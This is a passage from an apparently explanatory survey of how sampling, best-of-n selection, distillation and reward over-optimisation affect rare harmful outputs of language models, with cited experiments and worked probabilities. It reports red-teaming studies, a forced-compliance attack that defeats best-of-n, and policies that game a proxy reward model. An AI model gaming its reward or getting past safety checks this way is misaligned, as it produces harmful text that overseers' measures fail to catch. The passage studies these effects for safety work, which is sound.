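A test with more samples per prompt found a small effect in the other direction. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 replies to each prompt from one small Gemma model at each temperature. The failure rate, counting both harmful replies and missing refusals, was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Lowering the temperature therefore can't remove most of the failures, since they also occur under greedy decoding (temperature 0).

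### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

Developers sometimes want high temperatures, for instance to get varied stories or several different attempts at a problem. Newer truncation methods keep the text coherent at temperatures where it used to break down, but they don't preserve the model's refusals.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, propose checking whether the greedy reply is a refusal before sampling at a high temperature. The software decodes greedily and, after each token, compares the text so far with a list of the model's known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples a reply at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the software finishes the greedy reply and returns it as the refusal.

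The check is usually short because refusals start predictably. On one benchmark, 87 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". On prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at a temperature of 2 differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. About half of those matched no known refusal opening, and the rest used different refusal wording.

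Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should refuse. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gated method kept 98.3%. The difference is larger when each prompt is sampled repeatedly. In ten tries, ordinary sampling gave at least one coherent non-refusal on 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model. With the gate, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

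When the model didn't refuse, the gate increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas decoding a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding still got an ordinary high-temperature sample. Most of the remaining misses were refusals with unusual openings. On Qwen 2.5, the check failed to recognise 20.3% of greedy refusals, although about four in five of the resulting samples refused anyway.

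When the greedy reply is a refusal, as in the 5% example, the method returns it every time. In the 55% example, the greedy reply starts a harmful answer, so the gate samples as usual and adds no protection, as the paper's ethics statement acknowledges. The method also preserves needless refusals of harmless requests.

### From one reply to ten million

A probability too small to notice in testing can still produce bad replies in use. If each of $N$ replies independently has probability $p$ of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply is

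$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

With $p$ at one in a million:

| Replies | Expected bad replies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance of at least one low-ranked reply below 1% over ten million replies, the probability $p$ of a low-ranked reply on each sample would have to be below about one in a billion. That is far rarer than anything training is likely to sample and correct.

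Ordinary tests can't rule out rare bad replies. If a developer samples 10,000 replies and finds nothing wrong, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on $p$, the probability of a bad reply, is about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow about 3,000 bad replies in ten million. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about 3 million clean replies.

Decoding settings can have a large effect at this scale. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of one in 1,000 at a temperature of 1. Ten million replies to such prompts would include about 10,000 that start that way. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability falls to about one in a million, leaving about 10. Top-p sampling at 0.9 leaves none, provided a refusal has nearly all the remaining probability. For prompts like the 55% example, top-p has no effect and a low temperature makes the results slightly worse.

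Real failures are rarely spread evenly across prompts. If replies to prompt $i$ are bad with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad reply becomes $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. Failures may also cluster in time. Suppose they all come from one unusual kind of request, which users send in only one week out of ten, and which causes 100 bad replies in that week. The weekly average is still 10, but nine weeks in ten have none. A developer who checks only one of those nine weeks could easily conclude that the model is safe.

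In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many prompts carry a small risk of this kind. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests and, for each request, compared one greedy reply with 10,000 replies sampled at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one reply that a judge model labelled harmful.

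| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe under greedy decoding but differ by 10 points after 10,000 samples. Judge errors may inflate the figures in the right-hand column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful reply, even if the model always refused. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's error rate on their replies was lower, but the paper doesn't separate judge errors from real harm.

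The risk of a harmful reply also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for another.

### Forecasting from a small evaluation

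In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at deployment from a test too small to contain them. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries can both produce a refusal when tested once, even if their elicitation probabilities are one in 100 and one in a billion. The highest probabilities in a small test give some indication of how high they will go in a larger set.

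The method first converts each probability $p$ to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among $n$ queries, they set the share to $1/n$ and solve for $\psi$:

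$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Converting back gives the forecast probability. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, about 1.7%.

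Most of the tests used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and were run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

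The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially risky, because many small probabilities add up. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

A developer can rely on these forecasts only if the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, which fails if users change what they ask or adapt to the model's answers. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times bigger than the tests. Extending the line to billions of queries assumes that it stays straight that far, which nobody has checked. Fitting only ten points also makes a forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

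Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because the model can compute that in a single pass. A real reply could convey the same information in many different wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled between 100 and 500 replies to each query and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, though these probabilities were much larger and so easier to measure.

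### Estimating very small probabilities

Forecasting needs an elicitation probability for each query, but measuring a probability near one in a million by plain sampling takes millions of replies. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. In their setting, the model decodes greedily, so only the input is random. They drew random strings of tokens from eight distributions and asked how often a model would output one particular token next.

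The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, so the researchers could find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in plain sampling.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

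$$P(\text{rare output})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rare output}]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the input's original probability, and the last factor is 1 when the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise. If the output occurs in 10% of draws from $q$, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution than under $q$, the estimate is one in a million. The output would typically appear many times in a few hundred draws from $q$.

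The other family of methods records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rarer ones, without needing to find an input that causes the output. The best version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion.

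Importance sampling and extrapolation methods both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation. If a model's rare failure depended on its input the way a cryptographic code does, nobody could find an input that triggered it, and importance sampling would not detect it. Extrapolation could still give a good estimate of the failure's probability by treating the model's output as random.

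In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the methods on the same three models and found that importance sampling has this weakness in practice too. For the rarest tokens, it often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

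Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the older extrapolation method, but more scattered. Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. The older method did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, as a developer worried about catastrophic failures might.

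These experiments involve a single token, greedy decoding and artificial inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out one dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about usually unfold over long stretches of text. Angell and colleagues come closer to that case by applying importance sampling to whole replies. They sample from a modified copy of the model that writes harmful text more often, then weight each reply by how much less likely it is under the original. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They could not reliably check estimates for much rarer replies, because their benchmark came from plain sampling.

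A developer could use the same approach with a reward model in place of the judge and count the replies that score below a threshold. This would estimate how often the policy writes text that its reward model ranks low, but it would miss harmful replies that the reward model scores too high.

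## Best-of-n selection: which replies it removes and which it lets through

In best-of-n selection, a developer runs the reward model while the policy is answering users and returns the highest-scoring of $n$ complete replies to the prompt:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i} r(x,y_i),\qquad y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

Like temperature and top-p, this leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but it uses the score.

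### How often a low-scored reply gets through

Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's replies to a prompt score below some threshold. The selected reply has the highest score of the $n$, so it falls below the threshold only if all $n$ replies do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability

$$P(\text{selected reply scores below the threshold})=q^n$$

| Share of draws below the threshold ($q$) | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
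|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | about 1 in 150 billion | negligible |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.0015% | negligible |
| 90% | 66% | 18.5% | 0.12% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

In the earlier prompt, a harmful opening has a probability of 55%, so greedy decoding picks it every time. If the reward model scores every reply with that opening below every refusal, best-of-16 returns a reply with that opening only 0.007% of the time.

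The low-scored replies that remain come almost entirely from prompts where nearly every draw scores low. Suppose $q$, the chance that a single draw scores low, is 20% on 990 prompts and 90% on another 10. With one draw per prompt, the policy produces about 207 low-scored replies, only 9 of them from the group of 10. With best-of-16 it produces about 2, practically all from that group. Extra draws help slowly on those prompts. Getting the chance of a low-scored reply below 1% takes 44 draws when $q$ is 90% and 459 when it is 99%.

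Policy training has the opposite weakness to best-of-n selection. It corrects common bad replies but seldom corrects rare ones, which best-of-n removes most thoroughly. If one in a million replies to a prompt scores low, choosing the higher-scoring of two samples reduces the rate to one in a trillion.

This arithmetic needs $q$ for each prompt, because an average over prompts can mislead. A policy might write low-scored text once in a million replies because every prompt carries that small risk, or because one prompt in a million always gets a low-scored reply. Best-of-n removes almost all the failures in the first case and none in the second.

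### What happens to each reply

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability of every individual reply. Let $F(y)$ be the share of draws that score no higher than reply $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that score strictly lower. If no two different replies have the same score,

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

The first term is the chance that the best of the $n$ draws scores no higher than $y$. Subtracting the chance that it scores lower than $y$ leaves the chance that it is $y$.

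One of their toy examples has three possible replies with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from lowest score to highest. Suppose these are an openly harmful answer, a vaguer harmful answer and a refusal:

| Draws | Openly harmful | Vaguely harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
| 16 | about 1 in 230 million | 18.5% | 81.5% |

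Best-of-n selection removes the worst replies first. The vaguely harmful answer is more common with two draws than with one, because selection often picks it over the openly harmful one.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) also shows that, under the formula, best-of-n multiplies a reply's probability by at most $n$. If the policy writes a bad reply once in 1,000 draws and the reward model wrongly ranks it highest, best-of-16 returns it at most 1.6% of the time. Policy training has no such limit, because with a small enough β the tilting formula can give nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring reply.

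### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Researchers usually describe how far best-of-n moves the output from the original policy with the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi\big)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the policy's replies that score below a given reply. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$.

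The formula gives 1.84 nats for $n=16$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. With 1,000 draws it gives only 5.9 nats, while Bai and colleagues' RLHF policies moved by as much as 100 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence, because its derivation assumes that the same reply never comes up twice. The formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely reply. If no reply has a probability above one in a million, the error at $n=16$ is less than 0.0005 nats.

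The error can be large when the policy has only a few likely replies. With two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at $n=16$ and keeps growing with $n$. The researchers found a similar gap on real prompts with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" A policy that nearly always refuses in the same few words would probably show it too. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore understate how well best-of-n performs at a given divergence.

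### Comparison with the tilted optimum

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, while the tilted optimum, the best possible policy under the KL-penalised training objective, depends on how far apart they are. The table compares the two on a prompt where the policy either complies or refuses, and refusals score higher.

| Policy complies before either method | Score gap | Tilted optimum, β = 0.1 | Best-of-16 |
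|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | about 1 in 2 billion | about 1 in 150 billion |
| 20% | 0.1 | 8.4% | about 1 in 150 billion |
| 90% | 2 | about 1 in 54 million | 18.5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 77% | 18.5% |

Best-of-16 does much better when the reward model ranks the replies correctly but by a small margin. The tilted optimum does much better when the margin is large and the policy seldom refuses, because it can raise the probability of a rare refusal more than 16-fold. (A real trained policy may fall well short of this optimum.)

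Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is still exactly the tilted optimum, but for a different reward, with $\beta=1/(n-1)$ (about 0.067 at $n=16$). Apart from a small correction for repeated replies, that reward is the logarithm of the share of the policy's draws that score no higher than the reply. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so this reward penalises the lowest-ranked replies much more than it favours the top ones over the middle.

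*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) instead keeps the original scores and finds that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n again resembles a tilted policy. That policy's β shrinks slowly as $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that, by definition, no method can achieve a higher expected score than the tilted optimum at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n comes close to that optimum by another measure, the win rate, which here is how often the selected reply scores higher than a single draw from the original policy. Best-of-n's win rate can't exceed $n/(n+1)$, or 94% for $n=16$, because the single draw has a one in $n+1$ chance of being the best of all $n+1$ draws. In the three-reply example, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n had almost the same win rate as the tilted optimum at each divergence, even though the two could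 give the replies quite different probabilities.

Earlier theoretical work evaluated best-of-n by the expected true quality of its replies and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n is optimal for win rate if the developer tunes $n$ properly and the policy and reward model meet minimal conditions.

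None of these results rules out a low-scored reply. A developer who needs a firm threshold can keep drawing until a reply passes it. That takes 1.25 draws on average when 20% of replies fall below the threshold and 10 when 90% do. The software also needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback, such as a fixed refusal, in case no reply passes. The threshold has to mean the same thing on every prompt, which reward-model training doesn't guarantee. Beirami and colleagues found that drawing until a reply passes raises the score with less computation than best-of-n but gives a worse win rate for the same divergence.

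### Why selection helps

Selection improves a policy's output only if its replies differ in quality and the judge can tell which are better. Researchers call the resulting improvement the generation-verification gap. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define it for two draws as the expected quality of the reply that the judge picks minus the expected quality of a single reply. They prove that it is a product of two factors:

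$$\text{Gap}=\mu\,\nu,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big],\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(p-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in true quality between the two replies and $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. The factor $\mu$ measures how much the policy's replies vary. The factor $\nu$ measures how much better than chance the judge ranks them, with more weight on pairs that are further apart.

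If a policy refuses a harmful request half the time, half of all pairs of its replies contain one refusal and one harmful answer. If refusals have a quality of 0.9 and harmful answers have a quality of 0.1, $\mu$ is 0.4. If the judge picks the refusal in 90% of those mixed pairs, $\nu$ is also 0.4 and the gap is 0.16, so selection raises the average quality from 0.5 to 0.66.

The gap can disappear when the replies are all about equally good or bad, as happens on prompts where nearly every reply is harmful. A better judge would not help there. The gap can also disappear when the judge does no better than chance. If the judge tends to prefer the worse reply, $\nu$ is negative and selection lowers quality, which is one form of over-optimisation.

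Motwani and colleagues measured the gap in fiction writing. Two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote several stories for a prompt and then compared their own stories in pairs to choose the best. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the results. The chosen stories beat single draws even when the model had only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model. Comparing every pair of 16 stories takes 120 comparisons, while a reward model would need only 16 scores. The experiment gives little evidence about how well models judge harmful text.

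Repeating a weak judge's evaluations only partly makes up for its errors. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) divides a language-model judge's ranking errors into inconsistency between repeated judgements and systematic bias. Averaging more judgements reduces the inconsistency but leaves the bias. For example, a judge that always ranks its own style higher will still do so after 100 judgements.

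### Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming experiment

Ganguli and colleagues ran the main early test of best-of-n for safety in 2022, when they had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful text from language models. They prompted each model with 14 example conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, honestly and harmlessly. At each turn the model wrote 16 replies, a preference model ranked them by harmlessness, and the crowdworker saw the two it ranked least harmful. The researchers tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each paired with a preference model of the same size, and crowdworkers made between 1,263 and 1,445 attempts on each. The researchers didn't vary the number of replies sampled.

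They compared these models with a plain language model given one example conversation, the 14-example model without selection, and an RLHF model trained on the same preference model's scores. They measured success by the crowdworkers' own ratings and by the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation.

The models with best-of-n selection were the hardest to attack at every size, but they did not get harder to attack as they grew. The RLHF models did, and at 52 billion parameters the two types had about the same average harmlessness score. The models given only the 14 examples were not clearly harder to attack than the plain models.

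The harmlessness score may overstate how harmless the selected replies are, because the preference model that produces the score also chose the replies. The crowdworkers' ratings avoid this problem but are noisy. When reviewers rated a sample of conversations with two of the other models, their agreement about which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

In another respect the test was harder than ordinary best-of-16, because the crowdworker continued the conversation with the more harmful of the top two replies. That reply falls below a threshold whenever at least 15 of the 16 draws do, which has probability

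$$q^{16}+16\,q^{15}(1-q)$$

If 90% of draws fall below the threshold and the user sees the top two of 16, the chance that at least one of those two falls below it is 51%, compared with 18.5% if the user sees only the top reply. Crowdworkers could also steer a conversation over several turns towards requests on which most draws were harmful. Both features may help explain why some of the selected replies still had very low harmlessness scores.

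The selected replies are likely to be evasive whenever the judge ranks an evasive reply above a safe and useful one. If the policy is evasive in 10% of draws, the chance that at least one of 16 draws is evasive is 81.5%, and the judge will then pick an evasive one. The selected replies can therefore make the policy look evasive on most questions when it seldom is.

### Helpfulness and later safety tests

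Selection also makes replies more helpful when the preference model is trained to score helpfulness. Bai and colleagues paired a 52-billion-parameter model with a preference model of the same size, trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and returned the highest-scoring of 1, 4, 16 or 64 replies. Elo scores calculated from crowdworkers' preferences rose at each step. The researchers' later RLHF models seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better, though they call this a very rough comparison because the models came from different stages of the project. They put the divergence of best-of-64 at log 64, about 4.2 nats, which is higher than the 3.17 given by the usual formula.

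In one safety test, the failures that remained after best-of-n selection were concentrated on a few prompts. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, drew 256 replies from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 714 harmful prompts. A safety filter, Llama Guard 3, discarded the replies it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected from the rest. A separate classifier then labelled the result.

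With one draw, 9.1% of the replies that passed the filter were unsafe by the classifier's standard. With 256 draws, 1.6% of the prompts that got an answer, at most about 11 prompts, had no safe reply to choose from. If every prompt had carried the same 9.1% risk, almost none would have lacked a safe reply after 256 draws. The total share of unsafe answers was higher, at 6.8% with one reward model and 13.4% with another, because the reward models sometimes ranked an unsafe reply above the safe ones, a form of over-optimisation.

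Best-of-n selection also works poorly when an attacker can make most draws harmful. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an attack that forces Llama 3 8B to begin every draw with words of compliance. With a small safety model as the judge, about half the attacks still succeeded against best-of-n. Two tree-search methods, which score partial replies and continue the most promising, let through about 70% and 80% of attacks for the same amount of computation. They call the judge so often that they have less computation left for exploring different replies. The test used few prompts and very short replies, so the ordering of the methods is more informative than the exact rates.

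### What selection costs

Best-of-16 generates 16 replies and scores each one with the reward model. If each reply is 500 tokens long, the policy generates 8,000 tokens, of which the user sees 500. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, the reward model was as large as the policy, so the developer had to run twice as many parameters as with the policy alone.

A server can generate the replies in parallel, so users don't have to wait 16 times as long. But it can't show the answer word by word as the policy writes it, because the reward model has to score the finished replies. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 samples when they collected data this way, and they raised crowdworkers' pay after the workers reported that these conversations were slower.

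Choosing among short blocks of text as the model writes the reply can take less compute than choosing among whole replies. Beirami and colleagues say it generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with an $n$ about ten times smaller.

Best-of-n selection lets the developer avoid retraining the policy. If people's preferences change, only the reward model needs an update, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. For a model with many users, though, generating the extra replies can soon cost more than a training run.

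### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Several methods try to avoid the extra computation by training a policy to write, in a single draw, the kind of reply that best-of-n would have selected. Researchers call this distillation. The trained policy, or student, needs no reward model when it generates replies. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, note that this reduces computation by a factor of $n$ to the extent that the student matches best-of-n. Gui and colleagues (2024) pursue the same aim with BoNBoN.

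The simplest version fine-tunes the student on the winning replies. This minimises the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over replies that best-of-n selects. Suppose 20% of the original policy's replies to a prompt score low. Best-of-16 selects a low-scored reply about once in 150 billion selections, so the training data will contain none. The probability of a low-scored reply therefore falls only indirectly, as the student learns to give more probability to the winners.

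The low-scored text that the student still writes also adds very little to the training loss. If the student writes such text 1% of the time and otherwise matches best-of-16, the forward divergence is only 0.01 nats. Over ten million replies to such prompts, that student would write about 100,000 low-scored ones, while best-of-16 would probably return none.

The backward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^{(n)})$, averages over the student's own replies and heavily penalises those that best-of-n would almost never select. For the same student it is about 0.20 nats, 20 times the forward divergence. Amini and colleagues minimise the backward divergence. But training has to estimate it from the student's samples, so, as in ordinary RLHF, it seldom corrects replies that the student rarely writes. Once the student's rate of low-scored replies falls to one in a million, even the exact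 backward divergence is only about 0.00001 nats.

Sessa and colleagues combine the two divergences in their method, BOND. It ranks each of the student's replies by the share of the original policy's replies whose reward is no higher, and estimates that share from a small sample. They tested it on news summaries with $n=8$, using 16 samples for each estimate. The version that used only the forward divergence produced replies that ranked lower on average than those from the other two versions. An equal mix of the two divergences matched best-of-n well on both. Sixteen samples give only a coarse ranking, because a reply in the bottom 1% and one in the bottom 3% will usually both score below all 16 and get the same estimated rank.

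The method can also work in steps: selecting the best of two replies and distilling the result, four times over, has the same target as best-of-16. If distillation were perfect, the share of low-scored replies would fall from $q$ to $q^2$, $q^4$, $q^8$ and finally $q^{16}$. In practice, each distilled model falls short of its target, and nothing checks its replies before users receive them.

A developer can restore some of that check by applying selection to the student's replies as well. If a student writes low-scored text once in 1,000 replies to a prompt, choosing the higher-scored of two replies reduces that to one in a million, and the student generates only two replies per prompt instead of 16.

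## Over-optimisation: when higher scores go with worse text

Best-of-n selection and policy training both make high-scoring replies more common. This improves a model's output only while high scores go with good text. If a developer keeps optimising for the score, it often continues to rise after quality has levelled off, and quality may then fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The proxy reward is the learned score being optimised, and the gold reward is the standard of quality that the score stands in for.

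Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of the same law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples. Unlike an overfitted policy, an over-optimised one keeps its high score on new prompts, so a developer needs a separate measure of quality to notice the problem. Further optimisation makes this problem worse, although it also makes the low-scored text that survives training rarer.

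### One bad reply in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a policy's replies to a prompt are bad and the reward model wrongly scores them above all the others. Best-of-n then returns a bad reply whenever the $n$ draws include one. The probability of this is $1-0.99^n$, which is 15% at $n=16$ and 63% at $n=100$.

Now suppose that another 20% of the replies are bad and the reward model correctly scores them below all the good ones. Selection removes these quickly while it multiplies the misscored ones:

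| Draws | Bad reply with a low score | Bad reply with the top score | Any bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 16 | negligible | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 24 | negligible | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | negligible | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Three draws give the fewest bad replies. With 24 draws, the user does slightly worse than with no selection, even though the average score rises with every extra draw. The reward model in this example is good by the usual measure, since it correctly ranks 95% of pairs of a good and a bad reply.

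Policy training can increase the share of misscored replies more than best-of-n can, because best-of-n multiplies a reply's probability by at most $n$, while the tilting formula has no such limit. If the misscored 1% score one point above everything else, the best possible policy writes them 2.7% of the time with a KL coefficient of 1, 6.9% with 0.5 and 99.6% with 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three replies, where the rarest (2%) is the least acceptable but gets the highest reward. The reward still looks informative before training, because the better of the two common replies scores higher.

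### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then all at OpenAI, made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation in language models. The study needed too many labels for people to provide, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of replies, the gold model labelled the reply it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

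They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked the gold score throughout. Scores were shifted afterwards so that the starting policy averaged zero. Two formulas fitted the gold score $R$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

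The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha-2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. It would return to its starting value at $d=4$, or 16 nats, after about 24 million draws. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls more gently, because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$.

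Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it still predicted the gold score well when they checked it with up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and had a smaller fitted $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, whereas four passes over the same 2,000 made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, presumably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

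Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare over-optimisation between policies produced by different methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

Most of the training runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early, so it could keep the gold score from falling. But at a given distance from the starting point, the penalty raised only the proxy score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

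The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt the gold score can jump around, as it did when the policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among the answers:

| Draws | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
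| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
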